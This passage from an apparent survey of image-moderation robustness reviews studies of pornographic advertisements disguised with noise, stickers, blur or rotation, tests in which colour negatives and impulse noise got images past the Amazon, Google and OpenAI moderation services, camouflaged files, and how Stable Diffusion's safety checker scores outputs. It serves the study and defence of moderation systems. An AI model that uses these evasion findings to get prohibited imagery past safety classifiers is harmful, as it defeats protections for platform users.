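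Li and colleagues reported their findings to the providers. Amazon released an improved moderation model in August 2019, seven months after the study first appeared. The new model had a lower average miss rate, but only repeating the attacks could have shown whether it was also harder to fool with noise.

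## Altered pornographic advertisements found on Chinese social media, 2018

Laboratory tests had shown which edits could fool a moderation service. To find out which edits people actually used, Yuan and colleagues, from universities in Indiana and Hong Kong and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, collected 4,042,698 pictures from two Chinese social media sites in 2018. They found 4,353 pornographic advertisements that at least one of four well-known detectors missed. Most promoted pornographic films, websites or apps, and some promoted gambling or drugs. The advertisers had usually added specks or stickers to the pictures, or blurred or tilted them, but viewers could still see what they showed.

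### Collecting four million pictures

Baidu Tieba is a large Chinese forum site divided into topic forums called bars. The researchers' crawler continuously checked the latest 150 posts in each of the 63 most active bars to find advertisements before moderators removed them. Between 15 March and 15 July 2018, it collected 3,813,888 different pictures.

On Sina Weibo, a microblogging site, advertisers preferred to post in the comments on popular accounts. A second crawler therefore covered 76,763 accounts with more than 10,000 followers each and saved the pictures from the comments on their latest 100 posts. It collected 228,810 pictures between 1 July and 25 August.

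Tieba and Weibo both prohibit pornography. The crawlers found 3,395 of the advertisements on Tieba and 958 on Weibo, but the advertisements made up a larger share of Weibo's pictures (0.42%, against 0.09% on Tieba). The crawlers could not collect advertisements that the sites had blocked at upload or already deleted.

### How Malèna picks out an advertisement

The researchers' detector, Malèna, makes use of two things an advertiser can't avoid. The picture has to tell viewers where to go next, and it has to leave enough of the body visible to interest them. Malèna works in four steps:

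1. It identifies the file type and splits animations into frames. If successive frames are very different, as in a slide show, it keeps them all, and otherwise only the first.
2. It searches for text or a QR code and discards pictures that have neither.
3. It finds each person in the picture and classifies that region as explicit or not.
4. It sends explicit pictures to Google, Baidu, Clarifai and Yahoo's open model, and keeps those that at least one of them misses.

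The second step needed a special method for QR codes because advertisers had disguised many of them. A scanner usually turns a picture black and white at one brightness threshold, typically 127, but a disguised code may have "dark" squares that are brighter than that. Malèna tries seven thresholds from 31 to 223. In each black-and-white version, it looks for three similar shapes whose centres form a right-angled triangle with two equal sides, as the corner marks of a QR code do. The method correctly separated 50 pictures with disguised codes from 50 without codes. ZBar, a common open-source scanner, could not read 595 of the 1,430 QR codes in the advertisements, although the messaging app WeChat could.

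In the third step, Malèna uses Mask R-CNN, a network that draws a box around each object and marks the pixels that belong to it. Malèna crops every box that probably contains a person and passes it to a second network, ResNet-50. For each pixel, this network receives the three colour values and a fourth value that indicates whether the pixel is part of the person. The fourth value helps the network filter out background noise. Malèna flags the whole picture if it detects one explicit region, so an advertiser has to alter every region that shows sexual content to avoid detection.

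The second network's performance depended heavily on the innocent pictures used to train it. The researchers trained it on 85,000 pornographic pictures and tried three sets of innocent ones. They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the network scores a random pornographic picture higher than a random innocent one. Guessing gives 0.5. Celebrity photographs alone gave 0.64, and adding pictures of women in everyday clothes raised this to 0.72. Then adding pictures of athletes, single body parts and items of clothing raised it to 0.94, probably because the network had to learn that bare skin is not always pornographic.

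### How reliable the count is

Yuan and colleagues tested Malèna on 500 pictures they had labelled by hand, half of them altered advertisements. It flagged 233, 212 of them correctly. Its precision, the share of flagged pictures that were altered advertisements, was 91%, and its recall, the share of altered advertisements that it flagged, was 85%. The 21 false alarms were pictures of women, comics, athletes, hands and feet. It missed 38 advertisements, 26 of them because it did not find the text. The researchers had also used these 500 pictures to compare their training sets, so the figures may be slightly too high.

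The 91% doesn't apply to the full collection, because advertisements made up far less than half of it. Malèna wrongly flagged 21 of the 250 innocent test pictures, or 8.4%. At that rate it would have raised about 340,000 false alarms among four million pictures, yet the final set contains only 4,353 pictures. Either the innocent test pictures were unusually difficult, although the paper describes them as a random sample, or someone removed false alarms from the final set. The paper's introduction calls the advertisements "confirmed" but doesn't explain how they were confirmed.

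Malèna also does not check pictures for alterations, so an ordinary pornographic photograph with a web address would enter the set if Clarifai missed it. The paper's counts imply that at least 88 of the 4,353 pictures show none of the seven techniques it lists.

### Seven techniques

| Technique | Pictures | Share of the set |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 2,130 | 48.9% |
| Occlusion, such as stickers over parts of the body | 1,517 | 34.8% |
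| Rotation | 1,083 | 24.9% |
| Blur | 829 | 19.0% |
| Colour change | 160 | 3.7% |
| Texture, such as a brick pattern over the picture | 132 | 3.0% |
| Transparency and overlay | 46 | 1.1% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some pictures combined techniques. At least three techniques appear in 816 pictures, or 18.7% of the set (the paper prints 19.8%). One unusual file showed different content on a white background than on a black one, so what viewers saw depended on their browser.

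These shares reflect the habits of a few busy advertisers more than evasion in general. Yuan and colleagues grouped pictures that shared contact details or the same explicit content. The three largest groups contain 2,458 pictures, more than half of the set. In the largest group, 1,238 of the 1,325 pictures were variants of a single image with different combinations of noise, blur, stickers and other edits. The order of the table might well have been different if that advertiser had preferred rotation to noise.

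### What the four detectors missed

| Detector | Pictures detected | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Yahoo's open model | 1,728 | 39.7% |
| Baidu | 1,546 | 35.5% |
| Google | 1,310 | 30.1% |
| Clarifai | 1,242 | 28.5% |

The paper gives Google's rate as 30.9%, but 1,310 of 4,353 is 30.1%. Yuan and colleagues report that 35.6% of the pictures escaped all four detectors. They don't say which of Google's five likelihood ratings, or what score from Yahoo's model, counted as a detection.

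Google's 30.1% detection rate covers only pictures that at least one of the four detectors missed, because Malèna's last step discarded every picture that all four caught. Google's rate for all the altered pornography the crawlers found could have been much higher. Suppose they had found 10,000 altered advertisements and all four detectors had caught 5,647 of them. Adding the 1,310 that Google detected in the final set would bring its total to 6,957, or almost 70%. The paper doesn't give the number of discarded pictures, so nobody can calculate the true rate from it.

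The detectors' ranking is more reliable than their detection rates. Each discarded picture would add one detection to every detector's total, so Yahoo would still lead Clarifai by 486 pictures no matter how many were discarded.

False alarms by Malèna would also make the four services look worse. If it flagged a photo of a swimmer as pornography and the services correctly passed it, the photo would count as having escaped all four. If 9% of the set were such mistakes, the share of real advertisements that escaped all four would fall from 35.6% to about 29%.

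The detectors often missed different pictures. Together they caught 64.4% of the set, while the best single detector caught 39.7%. A site that used all four would have stopped many more of these advertisements, but it would also have paid for several services and dealt with false alarms from every detector.

Baidu's result also shows that a good detector doesn't help if a site doesn't act on it. Its commercial service flagged 1,546 pictures, but only 958 in the set came from Weibo, so at least 588 of the flagged pictures must have appeared on Tieba, Baidu's own forum. Baidu may not have used the service there, or may have used it with a higher threshold or only after publication.

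### One edit at a time

Yuan and colleagues also ran a controlled test, which avoids the selection problem because they chose the pictures without regard to whether any detector had missed them. They applied five of the seven techniques, at four settings each, to 250 ordinary pornographic pictures. They then sent the originals and the altered versions, 5,250 pictures in total, to Google's service and Yahoo's model. They report the results only as graphs.

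Stronger blur and transparency impaired detection more. Google withstood both better than Yahoo but was more sensitive to noise. Dooley and colleagues later guessed that Google removed noise before detecting faces, but this result is no evidence that SafeSearch did so effectively in 2018.

Noise had most of its effect at the weakest setting, and the researchers concluded in their conference slides that less noise is enough. But even their weakest noise was heavy, so the test doesn't show what light noise would have done. If they measured variance on a colour scale from 0 to 1, as is usual, the weakest noise gives a PSNR of about 11.5 decibels on a mid-grey picture. That is about as much damage as 30% impulse noise does, and 30% is twice the average density that had changed Google's labels in 2017.

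Rotating a picture by 45 or 135 degrees made it much harder to detect, but rotating it by 90 or 180 degrees made little difference. Among the colour versions, green pictures were the hardest to detect and red ones the easiest.

The test left out occlusion, the second most common technique in the advertisements, as well as texture. It also applied each edit separately, while many advertisers combined several.

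### Skin colour, training pictures and damaged edges

The researchers attribute the colour results to red being the closest to skin colour of the versions they tested. They infer that both detectors use colour, probably skin colour, as evidence of nudity. That is plausible, but the greyscale test by Li and colleagues suggests that such detectors don't rely mainly on colour. Familiarity may also play a part, because a detector's training pictures probably include black-and-white photographs but few green bodies.

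Yuan and colleagues suggest that the training pictures also explain the effect of rotation. If a vendor trains its detector on upright pictures and on copies turned by right angles, the detector may never learn to recognise a body at 45 degrees. But a 45-degree turn also leaves empty corners, and software that fits the whole turned picture into the original frame has to shrink the body. A right-angle turn has neither effect. The experiment can't separate the effect of an unfamiliar angle from these side effects, and neither could the earlier rotation study with street photographs.

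They explain the effects of noise, blur, texture and transparency in terms of edges. The first layer of an image network responds to simple local patterns, especially sharp changes in brightness, and later layers combine these into shapes. Suppose an arm is 40 brightness levels lighter than the wall behind it. The strongest blur tested, which averages 9 × 9 pixel squares, turns that sharp step into a slope of about four levels per pixel. Transparency makes the step smaller, as blending did in the cat pictures. Noise leaves the step in place but hides it, because even the weakest noise tested typically makes neighbouring pixels differ by almost 100 levels at random. A network can average away only some of this noise.

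Yuan and colleagues compared the 64 feature maps from the first layer of Yahoo's open model for an original picture and its altered versions, and found that the edits had visibly degraded the maps. The comparison illustrates the edge-damage explanation but doesn't prove it, because they didn't measure the damage across many pictures or check whether detection failed most often where the edges were most damaged. The explanation also doesn't cover stickers, which add sharp edges and work by hiding the parts of the body that matter.

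### No sign of computed perturbations

Yuan and colleagues also checked the advertisements for the faint computed perturbations studied in laboratory research. They looked for clear, apparently undamaged pictures that had evaded all four detectors and found none, even when they included pictures without contact details.

Malèna might also have missed images with computed perturbations, which would have kept them out of the set. To check, the researchers made 200 adversarial examples for Yahoo's model with the Carlini–Wagner attack, a white-box method that searches for a very small change. Yahoo's model missed all 200, but Malèna detected 196. The researchers concluded that advertisers were probably choosing from a fixed set of edits instead of computing perturbations.

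The search could have missed two kinds of perturbation. The researchers considered only pictures that had escaped all four detectors, which would have excluded any that fooled only Clarifai, as a perturbation computed by querying Clarifai might have done. Someone sorting advertisements by eye could also easily have labelled visible perturbations, such as those from the query attack that Debenedetti and colleagues tested, as "noise".

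Still, the way the advertisers worked makes the conclusion likely. Of the 4,353 pictures in the whole set, 3,981 shared explicit content with at least one other. An advertiser who makes hundreds of variants of one picture doesn't need any particular variant to pass, and an image editor can produce them in bulk. On Tieba, 251 users posted one advertisement a total of 4,171 times.

The largest campaign ran from April to July 2018 and used 1,314 accounts to promote at least seven sexual apps. By 30 August, Baidu had banned or deleted 2,748 of the 3,080 Tieba accounts that had posted altered advertisements, while 399 of the 472 Weibo accounts were still active. Among the accounts still active on the two sites, the researchers identified 377 that advertisers had apparently taken over from ordinary users. A stolen account is a much smaller loss to an advertiser than one built up over years, so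 bans were probably a weak deterrent.

### Checking each person separately as a defence

Malèna's defence uses the same kind of segmentation network that Li and colleagues had used to direct an attack at the person in a picture. A noisy background or a sticker on one person can mislead a detector that judges the whole picture at once, but has less effect on one that examines each person separately.

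It is unclear how much better Malèna works than the four other detectors. Malèna found 85% of the advertisements in its hand-labelled test, but Yuan and colleagues don't report how the others did on those pictures. The larger set can't be used for the comparison either, because it includes only pictures that Malèna flagged, which makes Malèna's detection rate 100% by definition.

Yuan and colleagues did not test Malèna against an attacker trying to evade it. The 196 adversarial examples it caught had been computed for Yahoo's model, and perturbations often fail on a model with a different design. They acknowledge that an attacker who knew Malèna's design could alter a picture so that Mask R-CNN no longer finds a person, and Malèna would then drop the picture without classifying it. They expect this to be difficult because an outsider can't see Mask R-CNN's output.

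Malèna would also need changes for everyday moderation. It ignores pornography without text or a QR code, and its false alarm rate of 8.4% would overwhelm human reviewers if it held for ordinary uploads. Speed is a smaller problem because a site could divide the work among many graphics cards. On one ordinary card, Malèna took about 1.3 seconds per picture without the final check against other detectors.

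Finding the text may have become harder as well. For *Making MLLMs Blind*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) assembled 1,700 pictures with harmful messages that people can read but AI models tend to miss. They gathered 1,100 of these from online communities that try to evade moderation and generated the rest. The collected pictures include tiny, handwritten, distorted and partly covered text. Weighted by the number of pictures in each category, the published results imply that GPT-5 judged about 98% of the collected pictures safe and Gemini 2.5 Pro about 80%. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. The models might also have judged some of these messages safe in plain type.

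Training a smaller model on half of the collection cut the share of altered advertisements it passed from 95% to 13.5%, but raised its false alarm rate on harmless pictures from 1.6% to 8.2%. The share of messages it could read rose by only ten percentage points. Li, Ma and colleagues suspect that the model had mainly learned what such pictures look like, so a new style of disguise might get past it.

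### Evidence from other platforms and later years

Yuan and colleagues studied two Chinese sites over less than six months, and they acknowledge that this can't show whether the problem is regional or global. In a smaller check of 80,000 pictures from popular tweets, they found six altered advertisements (0.0075%), about a twelfth of the rate on Tieba. They attribute the difference to China's stricter censorship, which gives advertisers a stronger reason to disguise pornography.

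Illicit advertising could be common even where few pictures were altered. *Detecting and Understanding the Promotion of Illicit Goods and Services on Twitter* (2024) found that advertisers there used slang and popular, harmless hashtags, and put their message outside the main text of the post. About 90% of the posts were still up after two months, but almost 80% were gone after six.

The best evidence that altered images are a wider problem comes from Google. In *Benchmarking Robustness to Adversarial Image Obfuscations* (2023), Stimberg, Chakrabarti and colleagues report that people use such manipulations "daily and at scale" on online platforms. The researchers, several of whom worked in Google's advertising safety team, built a test from 22 strong edits, including overlaid icons, colour patterns, textures and blends with other photographs. They say these resemble edits they had seen people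 use against Google's own image filters. They give no counts, so their report confirms that the practice existed but doesn't show how common or successful it was.

The researchers applied the edits to everyday ImageNet objects instead of prohibited pictures, and adjusted the settings to lower a strong classifier's accuracy as much as possible. They then checked 50 examples of each edit and allowed at most two in which the object was no longer recognisable. Training a model to resist small perturbations did not help against these edits. Larger models did better, as did models trained with MixUp, which blends pairs of training pictures. A vendor that prepared only for small perturbations would therefore have gained little protection against the edits people were using.

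More recent cases often involve video or a harmless-looking cover. In 2025 the campaign group Global Witness set up TikTok accounts posing as children, with restricted mode switched on, and the app still directed it to explicit pornography. According to MyJoyOnline, a Ghanaian news site, the films were embedded in innocent content and had avoided moderation. The American radio station WJBC quotes the group as saying, more cautiously, that some material "appeared to have been spliced" into harmless videos for that purpose. This resembles the 2017 experiments in which researchers inserted pictures into videos to make Google's system mislabel them, but neither report explains why TikTok's filters failed.

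Some advertisers avoid prohibited pictures altogether, so an image detector can't catch their advertisements, however robust it is. In October 2026 Meta announced a language model for finding advertisements that look harmless but secretly lead people to illegal content, according to MediaPost's *Meta* (2026). Ofonagoro (2026), in *Meta Deploys AI to Catch Facebook Ads Linked to Child Exploitation*, adds that the company was testing its safety systems for weaknesses and evasion tactics.

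Research suggests that phishers, who imitate a company's website to steal passwords, use similarly simple methods. *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models* (2025) examined 451,000 real phishing sites and found that some evaded visual detectors by methods such as removing the company's logo. Others imitated harmless logos or attacked the detection system more directly. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023), a position paper by Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, states the general argument in its title and includes a study of 100 phishing pages that had evaded detection. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same point about network intrusions, citing Apruzzese's finding that there was no concrete evidence that a real intruder had ever used gradients to avoid detection.

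The lack of known cases is weaker evidence for images than it may seem. Researchers can recognise a sticker or a tilted picture at a glance, but a faintly perturbed picture that gets past a filter looks like any other pornographic picture the filter missed. An investigator would usually need the original picture or the attacker's record of queries to identify it.

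## The same simple edits tried on three commercial services in 2026

The kinds of edits advertisers used in 2018 still get some pornography past commercial services. In July 2026, Alecci and colleagues reported on about 600,000 queries to moderation services from OpenAI, Amazon and Google. After the researchers turned pornographic pictures into colour negatives, Amazon's service passed 44% of those it had originally flagged. Google's and OpenAI's services each passed fewer than a tenth of the negatives, but about three in ten of the pictures with random specks added.

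### Three services and seven edits

OpenAI's service, omni-moderation, is newer than Amazon's and Google's. It is free, checks both text and images, and is based on GPT-4o, a general-purpose model. Alecci and colleagues wanted to know whether the move from specialised classifiers to large general models had made image moderation harder to fool. Their test can't answer that, because only omni-moderation is known to use a general model, and Amazon and Google have not published enough to show which kind they use.

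The comparison used 1,000 pornographic images drawn at random from LSPD, a research collection of more than 500,000 pornographic and ordinary images. A sample of about 665 would have been enough to estimate a percentage to within five points with 99% confidence.

None of the seven edits depends on the service under attack. Converting to greyscale, inverting the colours and reordering the red, green and blue channels each have a fixed effect. The other four edits, Gaussian noise, impulse noise and two kinds of blur, have adjustable strength and probably account for most of the queries. If the researchers altered only flagged pictures, 600,000 queries would allow about 29 strengths of each adjustable edit.

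### Which pictures counted

The researchers first submitted every picture unaltered. Amazon flagged 962 of the 1,000, Google 985 and OpenAI 912. The attack success rates for each service cover only the pictures it flagged, a precaution Goodman and Wei apparently did not take with their cat pictures. All three services flagged at least 859 of the same pictures, even if no two missed the same one, so they are much easier to compare than the services in the 2019 study of five platforms.

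OpenAI's service returns its own decision on whether to flag an image. For Amazon, the researchers counted any moderation label as a flag, and for Google, they counted a rating of "likely" or "very likely" in any category they considered. The Amazon rule makes it harder for an attack to succeed than it would be on many real sites. If an edit changes a picture's label from "explicit nudity" to "swimwear", the attack counts as a failure, although a dating app that allows swimwear would publish the picture.

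For the adjustable edits, Alecci and colleagues also limited the damage. They used MS-SSIM, the multi-scale similarity score, on which identical pictures score 1. For each picture X and edit T, they set a minimum score τ and chose the strongest tested version that still met it:

ε(τ) = the largest ε for which MS-SSIM(X, T_ε(X)) ≥ τ

The strength of the edit is ε. Suppose noise at four values of ε gives scores of 0.9, 0.75, 0.62 and 0.5. If the minimum is 0.6, only the third version counts, because it has the lowest score above the minimum. If the service passes the second version but flags the third, the attack is recorded as a failure, even though someone who tried several strengths would have succeeded. The published rates may therefore understate what a persistent evader could achieve within the same limit.

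### Negatives and specks

The counts below follow from the published percentages.

| Edit | Amazon (962 pictures) | Google (985) | OpenAI (912) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale | 1.77% (17) | 1.12% (11) | 4.17% (38) |
| Reordered colour channels | 3.12% (30) | 0.81% (8) | 1.32% (12) |
| Colour inversion | 43.97% (423) | 6.29% (62) | 8.11% (74) |
| Impulse noise, MS-SSIM at least 0.6 | 45.53% (438) | 31.68% (312) | 30.37% (277) |

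With 962 pictures, the margin of error is about three percentage points either way. Amazon's weakness to negatives is far too large to be chance, but Google and OpenAI are too close to rank on negatives or noise.

Amazon's results also hint at what its model relies on. Reordering the channels can turn skin blue or green, yet Amazon still flagged 97% of those pictures. Greyscale removes hue and had even less effect. A negative changes the hues too, but it also reverses light and dark. The model may depend on ordinary shading, or its training pictures may have included few negatives. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, but both suggest that training on negatives could reduce the problem.

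The smallest rates deserve some caution, because a few pictures close to the threshold might pass after any change, even a harmless one such as saving the file again. For example, only eight of Google's 985 pictures passed after the channels were reordered, and Alecci and colleagues report no control for this effect. A control would make little difference to the results for noise or to Amazon's result for negatives.

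They also don't report how many pictures passed after at least one of the edits. At Amazon, the negatives and the noisy versions that passed could come from largely the same originals or from different ones, so the share of pictures that passed after at least one of these two edits could be anywhere from 46% to 90%.

### Self-harm, violence and memes

Because OpenAI's service is free, Alecci and colleagues could test it on two more collections. They took 3,010 pictures in the categories of sexual content, violence and self-harm from UnsafeBench, a set of images for testing safety classifiers. OpenAI flagged 704. It also flagged 1,337 of 11,605 pictures from Meta's Hateful Memes collection, in which the meaning often depends on the picture and caption together. Both collections include harmless pictures, so not every unflagged picture is a mistake.

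| Edit, on OpenAI's service | Pornography (912 pictures) | UnsafeBench (704) | Hateful Memes (1,337) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale | 4.17% | 16.34% | 13.61% |
| Reordered colour channels | 1.32% | 16.90% | 14.14% |
| Colour inversion | 8.11% | 34.66% | 21.47% |

Every fixed edit worked better on these two collections than on pornography. Reordering the channels got about 13 times as large a share of pictures through for UnsafeBench as for pornography. Borderline pictures may explain much of the gap, because a mild edit can push a picture that barely crosses the threshold back below it. The service flagged 91% of the pornographic pictures, which suggests that most were blatant. The paper reports verdicts but not scores, so it doesn't show how many of the flagged pictures were close to the threshold.

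Among the UnsafeBench pictures, edited self-harm images consistently got past the services most often, followed by sexual content. Violent images got through least often at most similarity limits. The researchers averaged these results over all the edits and show them only in a graph, without saying how many of the 704 flagged pictures were in each category. The ranking is therefore clearer than the size of the differences. A weakness on self-harm would still be worrying, because a site may want to remove such pictures quickly and offer help to the person who posted them.

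The edits made OpenAI's service miss some of the memes it had originally flagged, but this result doesn't test whether the service detects hate. OpenAI lists hate and harassment as text-only categories and warns that a picture sent without accompanying text scores zero for them. Alecci and colleagues sent each meme as a picture alone, with its caption inside the image, so the 1,337 flagged memes must have triggered a category that supports images, such as violence or sexual content. The researchers knew about the text-only restriction and dropped the unsupported categories from UnsafeBench, yet they present the memes as a test of understanding pictures and text together.

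### Noise with no limit on damage

In a separate analysis, the researchers removed the similarity limit and looked for the weakest version of each edit that got a pornographic picture past OpenAI. At some strength, Gaussian noise succeeded on all 912 pictures and impulse noise on all but four. Gaussian blur succeeded on 89%, and box blur, which replaces each pixel with the plain average of its surroundings, succeeded on 86%.

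As Alecci and colleagues acknowledge, such rates say very little without a limit on damage.

The strength at which the service first failed is more informative. For both kinds of noise, the median was about 0.4 of the strongest setting tested. The researchers conclude that low or moderate strengths often suffice, but what counts as "moderate" depends on the strongest setting they tested. If that was a noise density of 25%, a value of 0.4 would mean 10%, and a person could still easily recognise most photographs. If it was 100%, the same value would mean 40%, and recognising them would be much harder.

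### Greyscale and noise in 2019 and 2026

Before Alecci and colleagues' 2026 study, Li and colleagues had tried three of the same edits on pornography detectors, including Amazon's and Google's. The 2026 study adds OpenAI's service, a much larger sample and an explicit limit on damage to the image, but it doesn't compare its results with the earlier ones. Alecci and colleagues call the robustness of commercial image moderation to simple edits "comparatively underexplored" and write that earlier tests of such edits mostly concerned general image classification. They cite none of the main studies from 2017 to 2019.

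| Edit, on pornography | Service | Li and colleagues, 2019 | Alecci and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale | Amazon | 11% of 84 | 1.8% of 962 |
| Greyscale | Google | 4% of 90 | 1.1% of 985 |
| Impulse noise | Amazon | 100% of 84, strength raised until it worked | 45.5% of 962, MS-SSIM at least 0.6 |
| Impulse noise | Google | 100% of 90, strength raised until it worked | 31.7% of 985, MS-SSIM at least 0.6 |

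All four rates are lower in 2026, but this doesn't establish that the services improved, because the 2019 pictures came from image searches and the 2026 ones from LSPD. Amazon flagged 84% of the unaltered pictures in the first study and 96% in the second. A better model would explain the increase, but so would more explicit pictures, which are also harder to disguise.

The noise results are especially hard to compare. In 2019, a density of 10% was enough to get every retained picture past Amazon and Google. The 2026 paper doesn't give the densities that correspond to an MS-SSIM of 0.6, and they would differ from picture to picture. Image size also matters. Li and colleagues shrank every picture to 224 × 224 pixels before adding noise, while Alecci and colleagues mention no resizing. If a service shrinks a large picture to a quarter of its width and height by averaging, each new pixel combines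 16 old ones and random noise falls to about a quarter of its strength, so the same density would affect a large picture less than a small one.

The definitions of success also differ. Li and colleagues say in one place that any new top label counts, and in another that the prediction must change completely. A fall from "likely" to "possible" at Google counted in 2026 but might not have under the second rule. Only repeating the 2019 test with the same files, strengths and thresholds would show how the services have changed.

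The low greyscale rates do agree with the earlier evidence that such detectors don't rely mainly on skin colour.

### A similarity score in place of viewers

Alecci and colleagues say the edited pictures remain recognisable, but they report no test with viewers. For the adjustable edits, the only proxy for human judgement is MS-SSIM, which works better for some edits than others.

MS-SSIM usually compares images at five scales, each half the size of the one before. Each halving averages neighbouring pixels, which cuts the strength of random noise roughly in half but leaves large shapes in place. At the smallest scale, only about a sixteenth of the noise remains. The standard version also gives the full-size comparison less than 5% of the total weight. A picture covered in fine specks can therefore keep a fairly high score even if most people would find it unpleasant.

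Negatives have the opposite problem, because a minimum score of 0.6 would exclude practically all of them even though they keep all the detail of the original. Wherever the original gets lighter, the negative gets darker by the same amount, so the part of the score that compares patterns takes its lowest possible value, −1. The researchers did not apply the minimum to the fixed edits, so inversion still appears in their results.

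Asking people what they saw in a few dozen of the pictures that passed would have helped with both problems. The Google researchers had done this on a small scale for their 2023 benchmark.

### What the vendors tell customers to do

OpenAI launched omni-moderation in September 2024. *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* said it would help developers build "more robust moderation systems". The accuracy figures in OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) cover only text. They range from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content, on a measure that combines precision and recall and has a perfect score of 1. OpenAI gives no equivalent figures for images, so customers can't tell from these figures how well the service detects harmful content in unaltered images, let alone edited ones.

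The September 2024 version is also the only dated one that OpenAI lists. The company plans to keep upgrading the model and warns customers that they may need to adjust any rules based on its scores. It recommends using the flag for a first decision and the scores for logging or sending cases to human reviewers. It also says customers should treat the scores as signals, "not as an automatic blocking decision".

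Amazon also leaves customers to decide from the labels which content is appropriate, according to AWS's *detect-moderation-labels*. AWS says that human reviewers still have to make the final judgement in nuanced or low-confidence cases. Its tool for this, Augmented AI, lets a customer send reviewers the pictures for which a particular label's confidence falls within a chosen range, or a random percentage of all pictures, according to AWS's *Reviewing inappropriate content with Amazon Augmented AI*.

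The first method helps little when an edit has removed every label, because no confidence value is left to trigger a review. Random sampling can find such pictures, but if a customer sampled 1% of uploads, reviewers would see only about four of the 423 negatives that passed Amazon's service. A lower minimum confidence might restore some labels and send more pictures to reviewers, but also cause more false alarms. The study doesn't report the negatives' scores, so it's unclear whether this would have caught many of them.

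Amazon closed its own review tool to new customers on 30 July 2026, though existing customers can continue to use it, according to AWS's *Use Amazon Augmented AI with Amazon Rekognition*. On the same day, Amazon stopped accepting new customers for Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks that had supplied some of the reviewers, according to The Decoder's *Amazon sunsets Mechanical Turk, the original "Artificial Artificial Intelligence"*.

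In its current SafeSearch guide, Google Cloud explains the five categories and how to send a picture, but doesn't recommend a threshold or discuss edited images or human review. In an older post, Google Cloud presents the service as an alternative to checking every upload by hand.

Alecci and colleagues conclude that sites should not rely on any of these services alone, which is also what OpenAI and Amazon tell their customers. They recommend combining several signals, testing regularly with edited pictures and sending uncertain cases to people. Sending only uncertain cases to people leaves the same gap as Amazon's tool, because a picture that fools a service completely won't be flagged as uncertain.

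### Two other tests of commercial services

In *A Wolf in Sheep's Pixels* (November 2026), Shen, Gong and colleagues chose 100 sexual images that services from OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Tencent and Alibaba all flagged. They then camouflaged the images so that software and human viewers see different pictures in the same file. None of the six services flagged any of the camouflaged versions, and nine general AI models that can interpret images also missed every one.

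Like the videos that fooled Google in 2017, these files exploit a gap between what a service examines and what viewers see, so training a classifier on noisy or inverted pictures would not stop them. The researchers proposed a check that compares what the software processes with what viewers see. In their main test, it caught all 600 camouflaged files and raised one false alarm among 134 ordinary photographs. The researchers reported the problem to the companies affected, and a major social media platform rated it high severity.

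In *Hate in Plain Sight*, Qu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested services from OpenAI and Google and two from Microsoft on 1,571 AI-generated scenes that each hid a hateful word or symbol. Human annotators noticed the message straight away in about two-thirds of the scenes and found the rest after blurring or shrinking the picture. None of these services flagged more than 2% of either the scenes with words or the scenes with symbols.

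Those results mostly don't measure evasion, though they look worse than the 2026 rates for noise. Qu and colleagues also submitted the 23 words and 39 symbols in plain view. The best commercial service, one of Microsoft's, flagged only five of the words and 17 of the symbols. OpenAI's flagged one of each, as might be expected from a service that doesn't score pictures for hate. If the researchers had counted only messages that a service flagged in plain view, as Alecci and colleagues did with their pictures, they would have excluded most of them.

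In one case, Qu and colleagues blurred the hateful scenes to suppress fine detail and then increased the contrast, which raised the share detected by GPT-4o, the model behind OpenAI's moderation service, from 3% to 70%. In the advertisements of 2018, however, blur had hidden pornography from detectors, so a site that blurred every upload could miss some of the content it already catches. Checking both the original and the blurred copy would be safer but would double the number of queries.

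## The safety checker released with Stable Diffusion in 2022

Unlike a site that accepts uploads, an image generator may itself produce prohibited pictures. Stable Diffusion makes pictures from written descriptions, called prompts, and was one of the first powerful generators that anyone could download and run at home. The British company Stability AI released it to the public on 22 August 2022 with an output checker, which inspected each picture before the user saw it. According to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release*, the software included the checker by default, and users could readily adjust its parameters.

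A diffusion model makes pictures by removing noise. During training, engineers add random noise to captioned pictures, and a network learns to estimate that noise from the noisy picture and the caption. To make a picture, the software starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, using the prompt as the caption. A number called the seed sets the starting noise, so the same prompt with another seed gives a different picture. Stable Diffusion works on a compressed version of the picture, then expands it to full size. The safety checker examines the finished picture but not the prompt.

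### From picture to verdict

The checker relies on CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on pictures and their captions. CLIP has one network for pictures and one for text, and each turns its input into a vector, here a list of 768 numbers. Training moved each picture's vector towards that of its own caption and away from those of other captions. A photograph of a dog therefore ends up closer to the words "a dog" than to "a teapot".

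The developers ran 17 phrases for unwanted content through the text network in advance. They stored the resulting vectors, called concepts, and gave each one a threshold. They also stored three "special care" vectors that make the checker stricter. The code from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software, works as follows:

1. CLIP turns the finished picture into a vector v.
2. The checker compares v with the three special care vectors. If any of them is close enough, it sets an adjustment a to 0.01, and otherwise a is 0.
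3. It compares v with each of the 17 concept vectors and calculates a score for each.
4. If any score is above zero, it replaces the picture with a black one.

The comparison uses cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two vectors:

cos(v, c) = (v · c) / (‖v‖ × ‖c‖)

Here v · c multiplies the matching numbers in the two lists and adds up the results, and ‖v‖ is the length of v. The cosine is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. With τᵢ as the threshold for concept cᵢ, the score is

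scoreᵢ = cos(v, cᵢ) − τᵢ + a

Suppose CLIP produced only two numbers per picture and gave one picture the values (1, 5). Suppose also that the checker had two concepts, A = (1, 0) and B = (−4, 1), each with a threshold of 0.20.

| Concept | Cosine | Score when a = 0 | Score when a = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.196 | −0.004 | +0.006 |
| B | 0.048 | −0.152 | −0.142 |

The picture normally passes, but if it also matches a special care vector, concept A alone is enough to block it. The checker doesn't add scores across concepts, so a picture that falls just short of all 17 thresholds still passes.

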